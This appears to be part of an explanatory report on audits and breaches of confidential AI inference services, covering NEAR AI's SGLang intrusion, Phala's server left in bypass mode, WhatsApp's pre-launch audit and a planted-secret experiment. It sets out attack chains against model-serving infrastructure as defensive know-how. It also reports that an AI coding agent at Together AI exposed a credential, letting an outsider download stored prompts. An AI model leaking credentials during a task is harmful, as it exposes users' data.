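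Meta fully or partly fixed 20 of the issues before the launch, including all eight high-severity ones. Trail of Bits writes that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, which is slightly generous because Hess and colleagues counted two of the high-severity fixes (for the image and for the list of chips) as partial. Users never sent messages to the version that the consultants first saw, which is the main benefit of auditing before a launch.

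Trail of Bits attributes the flaws it found to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to TEEs themselves, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Other services have made them. For example, no measurement covered RedPill's login key, which the operator supplied, just as none covered WhatsApp's environment variables.

### The audit beneath NEAR AI, Phala and Venice

The dstack framework underlies NEAR AI's and Phala's services, and through them Venice's encrypted mode. Two zkSecurity consultants audited it from 26 May to 13 June 2025, spending at most six person-weeks, compared with twelve for the WhatsApp audit.

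The auditors reviewed parts of two public codebases. In the first, they reviewed the code that sets up attested connections, the agent that gives containers their keys and attestation reports, and a tool for jobs such as disk encryption. In the second, they reviewed the operating system's build recipes and start-up scripts. They began with the attacker model and the connections into the confidential virtual machine (CVM), then examined what a malicious host operator could do to the image.

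Several of zkSecurity's main findings, including those about the firmware build and the guest agent in the production image, concerned trust in the host. zkSecurity also found that dstack's developers hadn't documented how or why they had hardened the image, so a later developer could undo a protection without noticing. According to zkSecurity, Phala dealt with the findings promptly in version 0.5.3 of the operating system.

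zkSecurity excluded the outside library that handles certificates, and its list of components names neither dstack's key service nor its gateway. It called the audit a solid entry point and recommended further ones. The key service would have been a good candidate, since staff at NEAR One later found a setting that makes it release its root keys without attestation.

The audit was also limited to the framework, so it didn't cover the model servers, the proxies in front of them, or the settings each provider chooses. A provider can therefore truthfully say its service runs on an audited framework even if no professional has audited the code that reads the prompts.

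### The breach at NEAR AI

On 8 November 2026, an attacker could have read confidential requests while one of NEAR AI's servers was processing them. The attacker had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source model server that NEAR AI runs inside its CVMs, and could run code there. NEAR AI (2026) published its incident report on 9 November. Miller dates the intrusion to between 6 and 8 November.

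From that server, the attacker moved to systems outside the protected hardware. NEAR AI confirmed that the attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product it had already retired, and plan and balance details for some of those users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't run in a TEE, and could see logs that contained two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or files.

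NEAR AI paused its cloud service during the investigation, as The Block reported. It fixed SGLang on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials, and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers.

People who used the confidential mode that day have learned the least. NEAR AI told users it hadn't contacted that they didn't need to do anything. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that the company hasn't said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. It also hasn't said whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs the model GLM 5.3 Flash on NEAR AI's machines. A service that doesn't store prompts can't tell customers which ones an intruder saw, though its billing records may show who was using the server.

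NEAR AI hasn't explained how the attacker got from the CVM to its other systems. A TEE keeps the host out of the CVM, but it doesn't stop an intruder already inside from reaching the company's other systems. An auditor should therefore list every credential stored in the CVM and every internal address it can reach.

Part of the weakness was publicly visible before the attack. SGLang has an administrative route for updating a model's weights, and data sent to it can run as code. An administrator's password is meant to protect this route, but Miller found that NEAR AI's public configurations never set one. The route therefore accepted any request that reached it, and a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy let an outside request through. One of the configurations without a password is for GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that Leo uses, although that doesn't establish which server the attacker entered.

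SGLang's previously reported flaws were also a warning. Earlier in 2026, a researcher at Orca Security reported several, two of which let anyone on the network run code on servers that exposed certain features. A notice from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described six more. According to thenote.app's *SGLang contains six different vulnerabilities including RCE, data exfiltration, and credential disclosure*, which reposted the notice before the breach, an attacker could exploit most of them without logging in, and SGLang's maintainers had released no fixes. NEAR AI hasn't identified its flaw by CVE number, so it may not be one of these. Even so, an auditor who had looked up SGLang would have had good reason to ask what protected it from attackers on the internet.

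### Two million planted secrets

An experiment that didn't test attestation revealed the breach at Phala. HD Moore, creator of the hacking tool Metasploit and now chief research officer at Dragos, led the experiment, which used prompts containing planted secrets. These included working AWS keys for empty accounts, SSH passwords, private web addresses and names of code repositories (Hackaday, 2026).

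Intruders had breached at least three providers. At one, someone had copied every request as it arrived. The requests stolen from two of the providers included some marked "zero data retention", which providers promise not to store. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to Network Security Magazine. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that attackers stole about 200 planted keys in the second half of October, and that none of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos told it. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes how the thieves tried some keys within hours and later used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

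A planted secret can be triggered without having been stolen. A Chinese AI lab opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts that Moore sent to its models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says that an automated security system had logged and opened addresses from prompts forwarded to it, and that it has turned the system off. An opened link shows that some software processed the text. A login with a planted password is stronger evidence of theft, because whoever used the password almost certainly stole it.

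Two other providers have disclosed losing prompts in more ordinary ways. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that an AI coding agent at Together AI exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts, and that a routing error at Novita sent some requests to MiniMax for more than five months. A confidential service that works as described should prevent a misrouting like Novita's, because an attested router refuses any machine that fails its test. It would prevent a loss like Together AI's only if the measured code kept no samples, which someone would have to read the code to confirm.

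### A Phala server in bypass mode

Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests that OpenRouter had passed on for one DeepSeek model. ENTER.CO says the compromise happened on 21 and 22 October and may have continued until 8 November, and that the attacker took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The dates overlap with the theft of the 200 keys, but Dragos hasn't said which providers lost them.

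Drawing on Phala's incident report, Miller adds that the attacker first got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which no TEE protected. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

Others had already warned about this kind of fault. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode. Miller's registry and Bednar had also each documented development images on Phala's machines. Developers need such modes to test software on ordinary computers, so the code will probably always contain them. Auditors need to establish which mode each production machine is in and whether the measurement would change if the operator switched modes.

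Customers who came through OpenRouter had little chance of noticing. A router of this kind reads each prompt before choosing a provider, so its customers don't have their own encrypted connection to the protected machine. OpenRouter would have had to check Phala's attestation for them, and it's unclear whether it did.

Accounts differ on which three providers OpenRouter then removed. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Miller lists AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Network Security Magazine wrote that OpenRouter had named none of them. Both lists include Phala, and Miller's figures support its inclusion because OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent nothing after 11 November.

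Miller observes that TEE providers are overrepresented among those removed, since they handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. But only one of the three removed providers was a TEE provider, which is very weak evidence about whether TEEs make a service safer. The case does show that a provider can sell only confidential inference and still not run its servers that way.

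### Reviews by volunteers

Professional audits are scarce outside the largest companies. Miller knows of only one professional audit, by zkSecurity, of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice run. Volunteers and small companies do the rest of the auditing, using public code and whatever evidence the machines produce.

Volunteers found the possible root login on RedPill's machines, the unset list on NEAR AI's gateway, and Venice's forwarding of prompts after a failed check. All three problems depended on how an operator had configured the software, so an audit of dstack alone would not have found them.

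teemoon came closest to preventing a breach. The company makes an Android app that uses NEAR AI and reviews each image that NEAR AI releases. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September they added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and requests from outside. They missed that one of the routes could run code, and they missed the flaw in the proxy. teemoon's own account of the incident admits that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain".

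The reviewers had enough information in September to recommend setting a password. A single bug can expose a server that relies on one barrier, and that risk justifies a password even if nobody has found such a bug. It isn't clear whether NEAR AI read the reviews. If it did, the finding probably looked harmless, because the proxy appeared to be working. An auditor who records a missing protection should say what would happen if the remaining one failed, and base the finding's severity on that.

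Four volunteer reviews missed Venice's answer-key flaw. KTibow, who found it, writes a blog series that traces which company serves the models that other companies resell. That work starts from what a reseller's server does with a request, whereas the usual audit starts from the attestation report and works towards the key. The different starting point probably helped. Reviewers who follow the same procedure can all miss the same thing, so a provider gains more from a second reviewer with a different question than from one who repeats the first review.

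### Which checks would have caught each failure

The table compares these failures with the checklist. It assumes an auditor who does each check properly.

| Failure | Item that covers it | Would the check have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's unmeasured variables and hardware tables | Expected measurement | Yes, if the auditor lists everything the host supplies |
| WhatsApp's reusable reports and false patch levels | Fresh CPU report | Yes |
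| dstack's firmware built to trust the host | CVM image source | Yes, if the auditor reads the build options |
| NEAR AI's control routes without a password | CVM image source | Yes, and teemoon found them |
| The bug in NEAR AI's proxy | CVM image source | Only if a reader recognises the bug |
| Phala's bypass mode | Fresh CPU report, and the same evidence for every further machine | Probably, if the sender refuses to continue without valid evidence |
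| Venice's replaceable answer key | None directly | Only if a reader follows the answer back to the user |
| NEAR AI's account records and older agents | None | No, because the data was never in a TEE |

Whether a sender could have detected the bypass at Phala depends on where it was. If the sender connected directly to the breached server, a missing or invalid report would have revealed it. If the sender connected through an attested gateway that allowed the bypass, the sender would have seen a valid report, and only a test with a deliberately failing server would have exposed the problem.

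Venice's case shows that the checklist's item on encryption keys is incomplete. It covers whether the client encrypts its prompt to the attested machine, but auditors should also check whose key the machine uses to encrypt the answer and who can change that key in transit. This adds little work, since the answer travels through the same servers as the prompt.

No item in an audit can rule out an undiscovered bug in approved software like NEAR AI's, so a person or an AI system still has to judge whether each program is safe to expose to strangers.

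The checklist also doesn't cover data that providers keep outside the protected machines. A customer of NEAR AI might have verified every hash and still lost an email address or an API key. At Phala, the attacker's route included the monitoring dashboard. Someone choosing a provider should ask for an ordinary security review of the account system, logs and monitoring tools, as well as the audit of the protected machines.

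### What an audit needs besides the checklist

Trail of Bits recommends testing with bad inputs, and NEAR AI's breach suggests a way to extend those tests. On a private copy of the published system, the auditor sends the public entrance requests for every administrative route, including malformed requests, and confirms that the proxy blocks them. The auditor then removes the proxy and sends the requests again to check that the model server also refuses them. In November, NEAR AI's model server would have accepted at least one because it didn't require a password. The second test finds this weakness even if nobody has discovered the bug in the proxy.

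Dependencies need their own review. The auditor should list every program that handles any part of a request, including those from outside projects, and look up the published flaws in each. How the maintainers respond to reports matters as much as the number of flaws. If they leave serious ones unfixed, the provider has to patch the program or isolate it. Turning off features the service doesn't use also helps. For instance, two of the flaws Orca Security reported endanger only servers that expose SGLang's image and video generation or its option for splitting a model's work between machines.

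Providers need repeat audits, but nobody can afford to hire consultants for six weeks for each of NEAR AI's releases. A reasonable compromise is a full audit whenever the design changes and a shorter review of the changes in each release. The shorter review should carry forward every open finding. The note by teemoon about the missing password was three months old when the attack happened, and somebody should have reread it when further SGLang flaws were reported.

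The reviews should also start before a company has finished building, as Trail of Bits advises. Before launch, Meta could still replace WhatsApp's bootloader and change what went into each attestation report, because no users depended on either yet.

A bug bounty pays people to check things the provider didn't think to check. Miller knows of no smaller private inference provider with a bounty that covers this software, whereas Apple pays for attacks on Private Cloud Compute. NEAR AI, Phala and Venice could each publish rewards for finding flaws in the model server, the proxy and the message format, where outsiders found the worst problems in November. A bounty doesn't replace a scheduled audit, because nobody is obliged to look, but it gives someone like KTibow a reason to send the provider a report and a clear place to send it.

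Providers now have less time to act on such reports. Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks and research on inference providers, and by November the attackers in Moore's study were using ARTEX, an AI-driven framework for breaking into systems. Auditors can use AI too, as NEAR One staff did when they examined dstack with Claude. A provider can run such a review before each release and have a person check the findings and confirm the fixes.
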